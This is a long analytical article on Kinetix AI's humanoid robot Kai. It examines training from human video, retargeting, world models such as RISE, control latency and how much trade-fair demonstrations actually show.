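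To test how much a robot can learn from human video, Ma, Bi and colleagues trained one copy of a model on 5,000 hours of it and another on 5,000 hours of robot data. They then trained both copies on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations. On a real robot, the copy that started with human video had a 52.5% higher success rate in familiar conditions and a 90% higher one in unfamiliar conditions. However, the team had chosen the human video for its variety, while the robot data came from existing collections with fewer scenes and tasks. The advantage may therefore come more from variety than from the human bodies in the video.

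Much human video is also unusable. *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduced about 104,000 hours to 50,000 by removing clips with hidden hands, sudden jumps in the estimated movement or long idle periods. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) kept only about 1,850 of some 18,000 hours. Computers can do most of this filtering, so human recordings are probably still the cheaper source even when so much is discarded.

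### The KAI Halo headset and its recordings

Kinetix AI collects its own data with KAI Halo, a headset with four cameras and motion sensors. According to 雷峰网, the head-worn part weighs just over 300 grams, and a phone app shows the picture and data quality during recording. The software reconstructs the wearer's surroundings and body movements and labels the actions.

A headset of this kind has to separate the movement of the hands from that of the head. If the wearer looks to the left, a motionless hand shifts to the right in the picture. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, a study by the chip company NVIDIA, handle this with

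W = T · H

where H is the wrist's position and orientation relative to the camera, T is the camera's position and orientation in the room, and W is the wrist's in the room. Motion sensors and fixed points in the picture, such as the corner of a cupboard, provide T. Small errors in T grow with distance. If the estimated direction of the head is off by one degree, a hand 60 cm away appears about 1 cm from its true position.

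雷峰网 reports that KAI Halo tracks the body with centimetre-level accuracy. That is enough for a robot to learn how someone carries a tray or leans over a table, but not how they thread a needle.

At the April launch, Machine Heart reported that the collection totaled 100,000 hours, crowdsourced in more than 20 settings. That is nearly five times the 20,854 hours in EgoScale. It is a lot for a company that was seven months old, but 83 headsets in constant use could record that much in about 150 eight-hour working days.

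The number of settings is harder to judge. EgoScale's main collection covers 9,869 scenes and 6,015 tasks. If Kinetix AI counted kinds of place, such as kitchens and shops, its 20 settings could include thousands of rooms. If it counted individual sites, the collection would be narrow for its size. That would matter, because when Yuan and colleagues trained on a single source of human video instead of a similar amount from several, the error in predicted wrist position was 2.8 to 5.7 times as large.

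It is also unclear how much of the 100,000 hours is left after cleaning. At the rates in the two filtering examples above, about 10,000 to 48,000 hours would remain. KAI Halo's share may be higher because its recordings come from a known device rather than the internet.

### Retargeting a long reach

Retargeting means converting a recorded human movement into one that a particular robot's joints can perform. Suppose a person takes a cup from the back of a table. Their trunk bends at a height of 95 cm, their shoulders are 45 cm above that point, and their arm reaches 70 cm. The cup is 65 cm in front of the waist and 85 cm above the floor. The distance from shoulder to cup is then:

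- standing upright: √(65² + 55²) ≈ 85 cm, which is 15 cm too far
- leaning forward by 30 degrees: √(42.5² + 49²) ≈ 65 cm, which is within reach

The retargeting software has the recorded positions of the person's hand, elbow, shoulder and head. It looks for the robot's joint angles q that make the following sum as small as possible without exceeding any joint's limits:

Σ wᵢ ‖xᵢ(q) − yᵢ‖²

Here yᵢ is the recorded position of a body part, xᵢ(q) is where the robot's corresponding part would be, and wᵢ is how much matching that part matters. If the robot has a waist that bends and proportions similar to the person's, the sum can come close to zero, and the robot leans, reaches and takes the cup much as the person did.

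With a rigid trunk, the software can only stretch the arm out straight and stop 15 cm short. The fingers then close on air, and a policy trained on this example would learn a useless movement. Engineers could move the robot 22 cm closer, unless the table is in the way. They could also discard the recording, or keep only its goal and let the robot find another route to the cup, perhaps from the other side of the table. If they keep only the goal, the robot doesn't learn how the person leaned and shifted their weight. Kinetix AI wants Kai's extra joints to prevent this loss.

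The example supports the case for the extra joints in Kai's waist and shoulders. It is much weaker support for having 37 joints in each hand, because the software can set only the 20 that have motors. For retargeting, Kai's hand is therefore about as human-like as the 22-joint hand in EgoScale.

### What a similar shape does not solve

The embodiment gap is the set of differences in shape, joints, sensors and strength between the body that produced the data and the robot that uses them. *ART* (2026) measured the effect of this gap by testing where a robot should grasp objects. A two-fingered gripper succeeded in 58.3% of trials when it used the places where people put their hands. A network that learned without this human information reached 70.8%, so using the uncorrected human data was worse than using none. The full method, which learned to correct the human contact areas for the gripper,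 did better than both.

*Cross-Embodiment Affordance Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) likewise found that the right place to hold an object depends systematically on the hand. A five-fingered hand like Kai's should need less correction than a gripper, but neither experiment tested a five-fingered hand.

Software can also narrow the gap without changes to the robot's body. In *Human-to-Robot Transfer via Bridging Representation and Action Space in VLAs* (2026), a training method reduced the distance between a model's internal representations of human and robot data by 59.8% on the study's own scale. The robot also became better at handling objects and performing skills that appeared only in the human data.

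In *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) include in the gap all the work needed to run a shared model on a particular robot. Engineers have to match the model's outputs to the robot's controller, get stable contact with objects, and make the robot stop safely and recover after a mistake. Giving Kai a human waist does not remove this work, and neither would perfect human proportions, because its motors differ from human muscles in delay, friction and strength.

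### Force and touch

*From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) notes that human video contains no motor commands. Video also shows very little of the force a person uses. A 300-gram glass weighs about 2.9 newtons. If the coefficient of friction is 0.5, a finger and thumb must each press with at least 2.9 newtons to hold it. A person pressing with 4 newtons and one pressing with 12 look the same on video, because the glass doesn't visibly bend. A robot that copies the finger positions exactly may still drop the glass or break it.

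This is the core of Brooks's objection to how companies train humanoids. The summary of Machine Heart's launch article cites him to support the idea that a human-like robot can directly use human motion data. But in his essay, he attributes that idea to humanoid builders and argues that this approach will not make their robots dexterous. He calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to take over people's manual work within decades. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) repeated the phrase in *Fortune* in February.

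Brooks cites two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she fumbles, fails to pick up a fallen match and takes about four times as long. She could still see her hand and feel the forces in her muscles, so losing fingertip touch alone made an ordinary task hard. But she did light the match, so sight and the remaining senses can partly compensate, at least for someone who has already learned the task with touch.

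Brooks also argues that earlier successes in machine learning started with better data. Engineers had spent decades working out how to record and transmit speech and images so that a person elsewhere could understand them. Nobody has developed anything comparable for touch. He thinks the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away, and that in 15 years the machines people call humanoids will not look human.

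Some later results count against the strongest version of his claim. The robot in EgoScale separated single cards from a deck, unscrewed bottle caps and moved liquid with a syringe, using cameras and joint readings but no touch sensors. However, for most tasks the team also trained its policy on about 100 teleoperated demonstrations, which recorded what worked when this particular hand touched the objects. The experiment did not test human video on its own.

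Brooks's argument is mainly about training data, and parts of it favour Kai's design. He points out that people also use their elbows, legs and the front of their bodies in skilled work, and Kai has tactile skin on much of its body. But the published descriptions of KAI Halo do not mention measuring touch. The headset can record that a person held a box against their chest, but not how hard.

### Three stages of training

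Kinetix AI's training plan partly addresses the missing forces. Machine Heart describes three stages:

| Stage | Data | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | internet data, simulation and the company's own recordings | general knowledge of how objects and people move |
| Bridge training | gloves and hand-held grippers | contact and force |
| Post-training | teleoperation of the real robot | matching the model to the robot's body |

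A hand-held gripper is a robot's gripper with a handle, which a person uses to pick things up while it records its own movement. It closes the embodiment gap by having the person work with a robot's hand, rather than by giving the robot a human-like one. The usual version has two fingers, which is a drawback for Kai. Gloves suit a five-fingered hand better, but they can make it harder for the person to work naturally.

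*Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) similarly recommends using human video to learn a task's purpose, the choice of grip and the order of contacts, and robot data to learn how contact behaves on a particular body. Zheng and colleagues tested a comparable sequence. They followed the 20,854 hours of human video with a short stage that used about 50 hours of human recordings and four hours of robot data, with matching camera positions. The robot could then learn a new task from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones. It succeeded in 88% of attempts at folding a shirt and 55% at unscrewing bottles. Versions that skipped either earlier stage failed.

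Each of those four hours of robot data was far more useful than an hour of the human video. Machine Heart gives no data amounts for Kinetix AI's second and third stages, so its account doesn't show how much robot data the company's approach saves.

### The robot that opened cans

In July 2026, Kinetix AI demonstrated the method at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. A robot picked up a drinks can, adjusted its angle, pushed an opener under the ring and levered the can open. According to the 网易 interview, 90% of the data used for this skill was egocentric data from people, and the robot made no errors in four days.

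The task is hard because an error of a few millimetres can make the opener miss the ring. If the human recordings were only accurate to about a centimetre, the robot could learn the order of the steps from them but not the final alignment. This fits the interview's account that the robot learned the procedure from people and the fine movements and corrections from real robot data.

However, the robot was a two-armed machine, not Kai, and 雷峰网 reports that a pair of robot arms gave a similar demonstration in August. Human recordings helped a robot without Kai's 117 degrees of freedom learn a precise task. This is evidence that human data are useful and that a robot may not need a very human-like body to use them. Kinetix AI has also run its table tennis system on several different humanoids, though each needed its own adaptation.

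"No errors" is also hard to interpret without the number of cans. If the robot opened one every ten minutes for eight hours a day, that would be 192 cans. With no failures in that many attempts, one could be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below about 1.5%. With only 20 cans, that upper limit would be 14%. It is also unclear whether the company counted a miss as an error, since the robot could realign the opener afterward.

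The 90% share does not show how much the human data helped, either. EgoScale's short matching stage was 93% human by hours, so the proportion is not unusual. To measure the benefit, Kinetix AI would have to train another policy on the remaining 10% alone. It could then repeat the comparison on Kai. If the human recordings raised Kai's success rate more than the two-armed robot's, or let Kai learn from fewer robot demonstrations, that would be direct evidence for the company's argument.

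### Do more human-like robots gain more?

Several experiments measured what human recordings add to a robot's performance, but they used different tasks and robots. Some of the largest gains came on robots that do not look very human. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) used robot arms with simple grippers and added a few hours of human recordings for each of four tasks. Success at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar kitchen rose from 32% to 71%, and the accuracy of sorting eggs by colour rose from 57% to 78%.

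| Experiment | Robot | Change in human data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kareer and colleagues, spice rack | arms with grippers | none to 3 hours | 32% to 71% success |
| Ma and colleagues, changed lighting and tablecloth | controlled by wrist position and gripper opening | none to 50,000 hours | 2.5% to 67.5% success |
| Zheng and colleagues, five tasks | two arms with 22-joint hands | 1,000 to 20,000 hours | task completion score from 0.30 to 0.71 |
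| Yuan and colleagues, 24 simulated tasks | two arms with fingered hands | about 19 to 1,850 hours | 38.3% to 43.8% success |

The table shows that a robot can gain a great deal from human data without human-like fingers. The rows don't rank the bodies, though, because the tasks and starting points differ so much. The last gain, from 92 to 105 successes in 240 attempts, is also small enough to be chance. A second kind of model in the same study improved by a similar amount, from 39.6% to 45.4%.

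Kareer and colleagues found that how much a model gained from human recordings depended heavily on its earlier training. With the same robot body, a model first trained on little or no robot data gained nothing, while one trained on many scenes, tasks and robots gained a lot. For clearing a table, they also compared human recordings with 7.45 hours of data from another type of robot arm. Both helped, but neither was as good as data from the target robot. The other arm's data had no clear advantage over the human recordings, which suggests that a similar body isn't decisive, although this was only one task.

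*Open-HumanWAM* leaves out even more of the human body, yet achieved the large gain shown in the table. It reduces each moment of a recording to 16 numbers, eight for each hand: three for position, four for orientation and one for how far the hand is open. The team left out body and head movement because much of it was irregular and irrelevant to the task, and because many recordings lacked complete measurements.

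#### Evidence in favour of likeness

The best evidence that human-like hands help comes from Zheng and colleagues. They pretrained three versions of their model, one on wrist movements alone, one on wrist and fingertip positions, and one on full finger movements retargeted to the robot's 22-joint hand. The wrist-only version did badly on every task, often gripping tools too weakly or closing the hand too early. The full-finger version was the most consistent. A robot with a gripper could not have used most of the finger-movement data.

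Yuan and colleagues found that more human data reduced the error in predicted wrist position by 10 to 20%, but did not consistently improve predictions of wrist rotation or finger movement. Their human dataset was about a tenth the size of EgoScale's, and they used fingertip positions, which Zheng and colleagues had found less reliable than joint angles. They suspect that tracking errors and differences between human and robot hands both contributed. A more human-like hand would help Kai with the differences between hands, but not with the tracking errors.

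Human pretraining also helped when Zheng and colleagues moved to a Unitree G1, whose three-fingered hands have only seven joints each. With some training on that robot, success rose by more than 30 percentage points on both tasks. They still expect transfer to improve as robots become more human-like, but they did not run the same tasks on both robots to compare the gains.

Most of these tests took place at a table, and Zheng and colleagues kept their main robot's torso fixed, so the tests could not have shown a benefit from Kai's waist or neck. *ActiveScale* (2026) argues that human head movements carry useful information, since people move their heads to look for objects and see around obstacles. *EgoHumanoid* (2026) used both human and robot demonstrations to train a humanoid to walk and handle objects. The human data improved performance on every task, and helped most in places where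 the robot had never trained. A human-like body is more likely to show an advantage in tasks like these than in opening a can on a table.

In the 网易 interview, the journalist points out that resembling a person does not automatically make a robot more efficient. Luo's larger goal, a model that works on many kinds of robot, is also in tension with the argument for a human-like body, because the better such a model becomes at controlling robots that don't resemble people, the less it needs a body like Kai's. Kai could still produce useful data. When it repeats a human movement, it can record the motor commands and the contacts on its skin, neither of which KAI Halo can capture from a person.

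## The world model: predicting the result of an action before taking it

A world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen next if a robot takes a given action. Suppose Kai's hand is 10 cm to the left of a full cup. Given the camera images and the command "move 15 cm to the right", a good world model predicts a spilled drink, so the robot can choose a different movement. In symbols,

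ŝₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

where sₜ is the state at time t (such as the camera images and joint angles), aₜ is the action, and ŝₜ₊₁ is the predicted next state. Feeding the prediction back into f gives the state after that, so the model can look many steps ahead.

According to 新华网, the British psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested in 1943 that the brain contains a small-scale model of reality and uses it to rehearse actions. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber revived the idea for neural networks with a program that could learn a model of a computer game and practise inside it.

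### Simulators, video generators and policies

In a hand-written simulator, a programmer supplies the equations of motion and the shape, mass and friction of every object. The simulator can predict a sliding box very accurately, but modeling cloth or a cluttered kitchen drawer takes a great deal of work. A world model learns from recordings instead, so it can handle things nobody has written equations for. However, its predictions aren't guaranteed to obey physics, so a predicted cup might sink into the table.

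Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Kinema4D* that learned video models often fail to keep a scene consistent in space and time during complex interactions. Their system calculates the robot's path exactly and uses the learned model only to predict how the surroundings respond. This division is sensible because a robot's engineers already know how its joints move its hand.

A world model has to produce different futures for different motor commands from the same starting point. A video generator continues a picture in a plausible way, often from a text prompt. If the prompt is "a robot picks up a cup", it may show the robot succeeding regardless of the motor commands.

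A policy outputs a movement. The usual kind today is the vision-language-action model, which NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* defines as a policy built on a model pretrained on images and text. It turns camera images and an instruction into movements without having to predict their results. NVIDIA calls a policy that starts from a world model or video model instead a "world-action model".

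| | Input | Output | Source of its knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written simulator | state and action | next state | equations and measured properties |
| Video generator | picture or text | plausible video | videos |
| Vision-language-action policy | images and instruction | movement | images, text and demonstrations |
| World model | state and action | predicted next state | recordings of actions and their results |

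World models also differ in the kind of state they predict. Many predict camera images. *PointWorld* (Huang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts how far each visible point in a scene will move in three dimensions. Others predict only a compact summary of the scene, which saves computing time. In October, AMI Labs, chaired by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, released a model of this kind called H-JEPA. Xinhuanet reports that it raised the success rate of planning in a simulated maze from 18% to 73%.

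Companies use the term "world model" loosely. Kinetix AI applies it to a three-part system, but only one of the parts is a world model as defined here.

### How Kai's three parts choose a movement

According to Gasgoo, Kai's action module generates several possible movements from the current state, and the base model predicts the states each would lead to. An evaluation module then judges each predicted sequence by its progress on the task and the safety of its contacts. Machine Heart adds a third criterion, feasibility, which presumably means whether the robot can perform the movement.

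Kinetix AI's launch description doesn't include a formula, but a loop of this kind usually works as follows. The action module proposes K sequences of H actions each. The base model predicts the H states that follow from each sequence, and the evaluation module gives every predicted state a score R. The robot chooses the sequence k with the highest total:

k* = argmaxₖ Σₕ R(ŝ⁽ᵏ⁾ₜ₊ₕ), for h = 1 to H

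The chosen action can be no better than the best proposal. If each proposal independently has a 30% chance of being good, at least one is good 66% of the time with three proposals (1 − 0.7³) and 94% of the time with eight. Each added proposal needs its own prediction.

Engineers have long used a similar method, model predictive control, to run chemical plants. The controller predicts the results of different settings over a limited period, picks the best sequence, applies only its first step, measures what happened and plans again. Frequent replanning limits the damage from a wrong prediction, because each new plan starts from a fresh measurement. A classical controller uses equations that engineers wrote for the plant, whereas Kai's base model is learned. The launch accounts leave out how much of a chosen movement Kai performs before it plans again.

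### An example with a cup

Suppose Kai has to pick up a cup of tea that stands behind a bowl, with a person's hand resting on the table to its right. The action module proposes three movements, and the evaluation module scores each from 0 to 1 on the three criteria. In this invented example, progress counts for 50% of the total, feasibility for 20% and safety for 30%.

| Movement | Progress | Feasibility | Safety | Total |
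|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the bowl, gripping the rim | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Around the left, gripping the handle | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.86 |
| Quickly from the right, past the hand | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.74 |

Kai goes around the left. Reaching over the bowl scores lower on progress because the base model predicts that the cup may slip. The movement from the right comes too close to the person.

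The result depends heavily on the weights. If progress counted for 80% and the other two for 10% each, the movement past the hand would win, 0.91 to 0.88. A weighted sum lets a movement's speed make up for its danger, so a designer would do better to reject every proposal below a minimum safety score and compare only the rest.

A wrong prediction can be as harmful as wrong weights. If the base model failed to account for the person's hand and the third movement's safety score rose to 0.9, that movement's total score would be 0.95 and Kai would choose it, even with the original weights.

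### What Kinetix AI has published about its model

Kinetix AI sums up the KAI World Model with the phrase "Design the World, Play with the World, then Learn the World". According to 雷峰网, the system generates a virtual world, acts in it, and learns how the physical world works by evaluating the results. The model can also reconstruct scenes. A separate evaluation model supplies the scores for reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trying actions and repeating those that score well.

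In September, 许 reported that the model combines video generation with "4D" modelling (three dimensions of space plus time). It uses one representation for walking, handling objects and doing both at once, and the company says it generalises across tasks and robot bodies.

The company pretrained the model on video data "at the scale of a million", which probably means about a million clips. A million 10-second clips would total about 2,800 hours, and a million five-minute clips about 83,000 hours, so the figure gives little idea of how much video the company used.

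A world model could plausibly generalise across different bodies. In *Ropedia W0*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained one model on about 10,000 hours of human video and 3,000 hours of robot video. It predicts first-person video for people, robots with grippers and humanoids with fingered hands. The team represented every body in the same way, by the position of its camera and a skeleton drawn into the picture. Adding more human video improved the predictions for both robots and people. That result supports Kinetix AI's use of human recordings, although better predictions do not guarantee that a robot completes more tasks.

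Neither 雷峰网 nor 许 gives a success rate for the KAI World Model. 雷峰网 presents the table tennis and can-opening demonstrations as direct evidence of the model's abilities, but other methods could explain both. For table tennis, *SMASH* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that estimates the ball's speed from its observed positions and calculates where to hit it. This doesn't require a learned model of the world.

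### RISE: practising in predicted video

The most detailed evidence comes from a robot other than Kai. *RISE* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from Kinetix AI, the Chinese University of Hong Kong, the University of Hong Kong and other institutions. Ping Luo is a co-author. The system has the same three parts as Kai's and uses them to train a policy.

The policy practises in predictions because reinforcement learning on a real robot is slow. The robot can make only one attempt at a time, somebody has to put the objects back afterwards, and mistakes can break things. The training can also make a policy worse. When the team applied a standard reinforcement learning method to a policy that sorted bricks, its success rate fell from 35% to 10%.

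RISE works in the following steps:

1. The policy looks at a recorded image from a real attempt and proposes 50 commands, enough for about 1.7 seconds of movement.
2. The dynamics model, which corresponds to Kai's base model, predicts 25 moments of video from three cameras over the same period.
3. The value model estimates in each predicted moment how close the robot is to finishing the task.
4. The policy trains on the proposed commands together with their score.

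The score, or advantage, is the average value of the predicted moments minus the value at the start:

A = (1/H) Σₖ V(ôₜ₊ₖ) − V(oₜ)

Here oₜ is the starting image, ôₜ₊ₖ is a predicted one, and V is the value. Suppose the robot is holding a blue brick and the current value is 0.40. If the predicted images show the robot moving towards the blue box and their average value is 0.46, the advantage is +0.06. If they show it dropping the brick and the average is 0.31, the advantage is −0.09. The software sorts advantages into ten levels, and the policy learns which movements belong to each, so it can learn from predicted failures as well as successes. In use, the policy receives a request for a movement of the highest level.

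Yang and colleagues tested the trained policy on a robot with two arms and simple grippers. The robot attempted each of three tasks 20 times: sorting coloured bricks from a moving conveyor belt, packing clothes into a backpack and zipping it up, and closing a cardboard box around a cup.

| Method | Bricks | Backpack | Box | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | 35% | 30% | 35% | 20 of 60 |
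| RECAP, reinforcement learning from recorded attempts | 50% | 40% | 60% | 30 of 60 |
| RISE | 85% | 85% | 95% | 53 of 60 |

The difference between 30 and 53 successes is far too large to be chance. Longer training doesn't explain RISE's advantage either. On the task used for that comparison, RECAP was still at 30 to 50% after an extra 50,000 training steps, while RISE improved with about 9,000.

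In a separate test on the bricks, the policy succeeded in 35% of attempts without any practice in the world model. Practicing new movements there, but only from recorded situations, raised the success rate to 40%. Allowing it to continue from predicted situations as well raised the rate to 70%. Most of the gain therefore came from practice in situations that the robot had never been in.

RISE reduces trial and error on the robot, but it still needs a lot of real data, including human demonstrations. Brick sorting alone used 3,063 demonstrations and 610 recorded attempts by the robot. The robot's success rate at sorting was 50% when real data made up 60% of the final training mix, but only 5% when it made up 10%.

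RISE also doesn't establish how Kai uses its world model. In RISE, the model is used only during training, and the finished policy acts directly, without comparing alternatives. Humanoid.guide reports that Kai predicts and assesses outcomes before it moves, yet describes this as a "simulation-first training approach". Kinetix AI's "design, play, learn" scheme is also a way of training. Kai may use its model both in training and before acting, but the published evidence of success is for training.

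### Planning while the robot works

A robot can plan with a learned model during a task, as Meta showed in 2025 with V-JEPA 2. Meta used about 62 hours of robot video to train the part that predicts the effects of actions, then used it on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. The arm's controller received pictures of the goal and of steps along the way. Using a method called model predictive control, it predicted the results of many possible actions, chose the action whose result was closest to the next picture, carried it out and planned again. The arm picked up and placed a cup in 80% of attempts and a box in 65%.

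Planning each action took 16 seconds, compared with four minutes using NVIDIA's Cosmos, a model that predicts complete video images. A robot that plans this slowly would take much longer than a person to empty a dishwasher.

A robot can also use a world model without waiting for a finished prediction. *MotionWAM* (2026) describes a humanoid whose policy converts a video model's intermediate calculations directly into whole-body movements while the predicted picture is still mostly noise. The policy runs in real time, and the robot can kick a ball or press a pedal. However, this method doesn't explicitly compare alternatives, so an evaluation module like Kai's would have no finished predictions to score.

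### How predictions and scores go wrong

#### Errors that build up

If each predicted step has a 98% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is 82% over 10 steps (0.98¹⁰) and 36% over 50 steps (0.98⁵⁰). To have a 90% chance of getting all 50 steps right, the model would need to be 99.8% accurate per step.

Real errors are not independent. A small error may do no harm, but a large one gives the model an unfamiliar scene as its next input, which makes further errors more likely. According to its model card, *RynnWorld 4D*, a world model for robots that predicts 25 frames at a time, may drift over longer sequences.

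Yang and colleagues limited this problem by making at most two predictions in a row from each recorded situation, about 3.3 seconds in total. Since the value model scores partial progress, the system never has to predict a task to its end. They also added noise to the dynamics model's input images during training so that it could handle flaws in its own output.

#### An evaluator that rewards the wrong thing

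Choosing the movement with the highest score favours movements that the evaluator overrates. Suppose all proposals are equally good and their scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the highest-scoring of three proposals will be overrated by about 0.08 and the highest-scoring of a hundred by about 0.25, so comparing more proposals requires a more accurate evaluator.

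Errors can also be systematic. A simple way to train a value model is to use the time elapsed in successful demonstrations, so that an image from halfway through gets a value of 0.5. But the model may keep raising the value after the robot has failed to grip an object, because the scene still looks like a later stage of the task. Yang and colleagues therefore also trained theirs on failed attempts, with a final reward of +1 for success and −1 for failure. Without this addition, the success rate for sorting bricks fell from 70% to 35%.

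Contact safety is the hardest criterion to train in this way for Kai, because nobody will let a robot collect thousands of examples of hitting people, whereas it can practise dropping bricks.

#### Poor prediction of contact

Contact changes the outcome of a movement abruptly. A fingertip that passes 1 mm in front of a cup leaves it undisturbed, but 1 mm further back it may push the cup over. The model has to get that small difference right, as well as the cup's friction and weight, which images barely show.

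An evaluation module that received only images like those in RISE could hardly distinguish a firm touch from a painful one. The images are 256 pixels wide, so if a camera's view covers 60 cm of a table, one pixel corresponds to 2.3 mm. At the chest stiffness used in the collision example, pressing 2.3 mm further into a person's chest adds about 59 newtons.

Kai's skin could provide the missing information if the base model also predicted touch, as one of Wang and colleagues' policies learned to do. The launch accounts do not mention whether the base model does this.

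Realistic video is also a poor guide to accuracy. One version of RISE's dynamics model scored better than the final one on a common measure of realism (61 against 67, where lower is better), but it predicted motion less accurately, with an error of 0.68 against 0.54. The policy trained in it sorted the bricks in 40% of attempts, compared with 70% with the final model. A convincing video from the KAI World Model would therefore be weak evidence that the model can help a robot act.

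#### Computing time

Yang and colleagues report that their dynamics model needs just under two seconds to predict 25 moments from three cameras, while Cosmos needs more than ten minutes. The 25 moments cover only 1.7 seconds, so even their model barely keeps up with real time. Comparing three movements one after another would take up to six seconds, during which Kai could walk about 8 metres at its top speed.

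Faster models are appearing. *Kairos3.1 4B robot 480P*, a model with four billion parameters, runs in real time on hardware suitable for robots, according to its developers. RynnWorld 4D can't be used in real time, according to its model card, unless someone first trains a smaller model to imitate it. A faster model makes it more practical to compare alternative actions during a task, but its speed doesn't improve its predictions of contact.

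### What has to run on the robot

In the 网易 interview, Kinetix AI says it divides the work between the robot and the cloud. Balance, collision response and table tennis run on the robot. The cloud collects data, trains models, distributes updates and plans tasks at a high level.

Physics largely dictates this division. A robot standing still with its centre of mass slightly off balance falls like a stick balanced on its end. If it does nothing, the offset x grows as

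x = x₀ cosh(t√(g/h))

where x₀ is the offset at the start, g is the acceleration of gravity and h is the height of the centre of mass. With a height of 90 cm, an offset of 1 cm has hardly changed after a tenth of a second. It reaches 2.7 cm after half a second and 14 cm after one second, when only a quick step could prevent a fall. An ordinary internet connection is usually fast enough to avoid this, but it sometimes stalls for a second or more, and a robot that depended on it would then fall over.

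Collisions allow even less time. In the earlier example, the arm had to start braking within 2 milliseconds of contact to keep the force below 280 newtons. A signal in optical fibre takes 1 millisecond to travel to a data centre 100 km away and back, and the wireless link and the calculation add to that.

Training doesn't have to happen in real time, and it needs far more power than a robot can supply. Yang and colleagues trained their dynamics model for about seven days on 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, then for three more days on eight of them for a specific task. A single H100 can draw up to 700 watts, more than the 425–570 watts estimated for all of Kai. Long-range planning can also tolerate short delays. If Kai has to clear a table, load the dishwasher and wipe the surface, a two-second delay between steps does no harm, as long as the robot can stop safely when the connection fails.

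Other companies also split robot control into layers that run at different speeds. Humanoid's *Introducing KinetIQ* (the name's similarity to Kinetix is a coincidence) describes four layers, from setting goals for a whole fleet of robots to controlling each robot's joints within milliseconds.

Kai's loop of proposing, predicting and scoring movements falls between its fast reflexes and its slow plans, and it's unclear from the interview whether the loop runs on the robot or in the cloud. In the cloud, it could use a larger model and compare more movements, but the scene might change before the answer arrived. In the cup example, the scene would change if the person just reached for the sugar while Kai's arm was on its way.

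## What the robots have done in public, and what is on sale

In July and August 2026, Kinetix AI showed Kai and its hand at trade fairs in Shanghai and Beijing, and the company's table tennis software competed in a tournament on robots made by another firm. Visitors often can't tell whether a robot handing over a gift is replaying a recorded movement, being controlled by a hidden operator or responding to its own sensors.

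### Four kinds of demonstration

| Kind | Who or what chooses the movements | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Staged presentation | staff, in advance | the body can make these movements |
| Teleoperated task | an operator, live | the body can do the task under human control |
| Autonomous task | the policy | the robot can do the task in these conditions |
| Repeated autonomous work | the policy, for days or weeks | how often the robot fails or needs help |

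Doing a task autonomously is still far from doing it reliably enough for useful work. If a robot succeeds in 90% of its attempts to hand something over, a visitor who watches three attempts has a 73% chance of seeing no failure (0.9³), but there would be about 20 failures a day in a shop where the robot makes 200 attempts.

Staff at a trade fair also choose the objects, the lighting and the place. Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, told an audience in Beijing in August that with enough data and training, robots can succeed nearly 100% of the time in a fixed setting, but their success rate falls sharply when the objects or surroundings change. According to 中国电子报, he would consider it a real breakthrough if a robot could follow spoken instructions to do about 80% of everyday tasks in an unfamiliar home.

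The next table applies these categories to the public appearances and to the laboratory test of the table tennis system, SMASH.

| Event in 2026 | Body | Kind | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap on the shoulder, July | Kai | autonomous reaction, by the company's account | no success rate |
| Blows with a board, July and August | KAI Hand | durability demonstration | fingers kept moving |
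| Walking, talking and giving gifts, August | Kai | autonomous task, by the company's account | no success rate |
| Test of SMASH | Unitree G1 | autonomous task | 59.7% of 642 balls returned |
| Game to 11 points, August | unclear | autonomous task | one complete game |
| Robot Games final, August | AgiBot A3 | autonomous task with external cameras | lost 0–2 |

### Shanghai: a tap and a wooden board

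At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July, a staff member lightly tapped Kai's shoulder from the side, and Kai detected the touch and responded, according to 网易. This tested the body skin directly, but the test was easy. An ordinary tap on the shoulder probably peaks at a few newtons, at least ten times the 0.1 newtons that the skin is supposed to detect.

A slow-motion video could help rule out a hidden operator. A person who sees the tap and presses a button needs about a quarter of a second, while a controller connected to the skin could start a movement in well under a tenth of a second. Kinetix AI would also have to count how many taps Kai missed and how often it reacted when nobody had touched it, because a robot that turns its head every few seconds will sometimes move just after a tap by coincidence.

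On the other side of the stand, staff struck the KAI Hand with a wooden board while its fingers were moving, and the fingers kept moving. 雷峰网 reports that visitors could swing the board themselves at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August. This makes the demonstration a little more convincing, because staff no longer chose every blow. The demonstration tests the hand's mechanics rather than the policy that controls it, since the fingers could pass by repeating a recorded movement.

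Fingers that still move after a blow may have lost accuracy. A stronger test would measure the fingertips' positions before and after each blow and count the blows until something broke. A hand that bumped into something 50 times a day in a kitchen would have to survive about 18,000 knocks a year, most of them much weaker than a blow with a board.

### Beijing: walking, talking and handing over gifts

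雷峰网 reports that Kai did more in Beijing, where it walked through the exhibition area to visitors, answered their questions aloud using a built-in language model, picked up small objects and handed over gifts. That account reads much like a company announcement. A short news report by 凤凰网科技 also describes Kai as walking autonomously.

Conversation is the weakest evidence of the robot's abilities, because a phone running the same language model could answer the same questions. Walking among visitors is harder, since people stop and change direction without warning. But exhibition hall floors are flat, and it is unclear how much staff cleared the way or whether one of them could take over by remote control.

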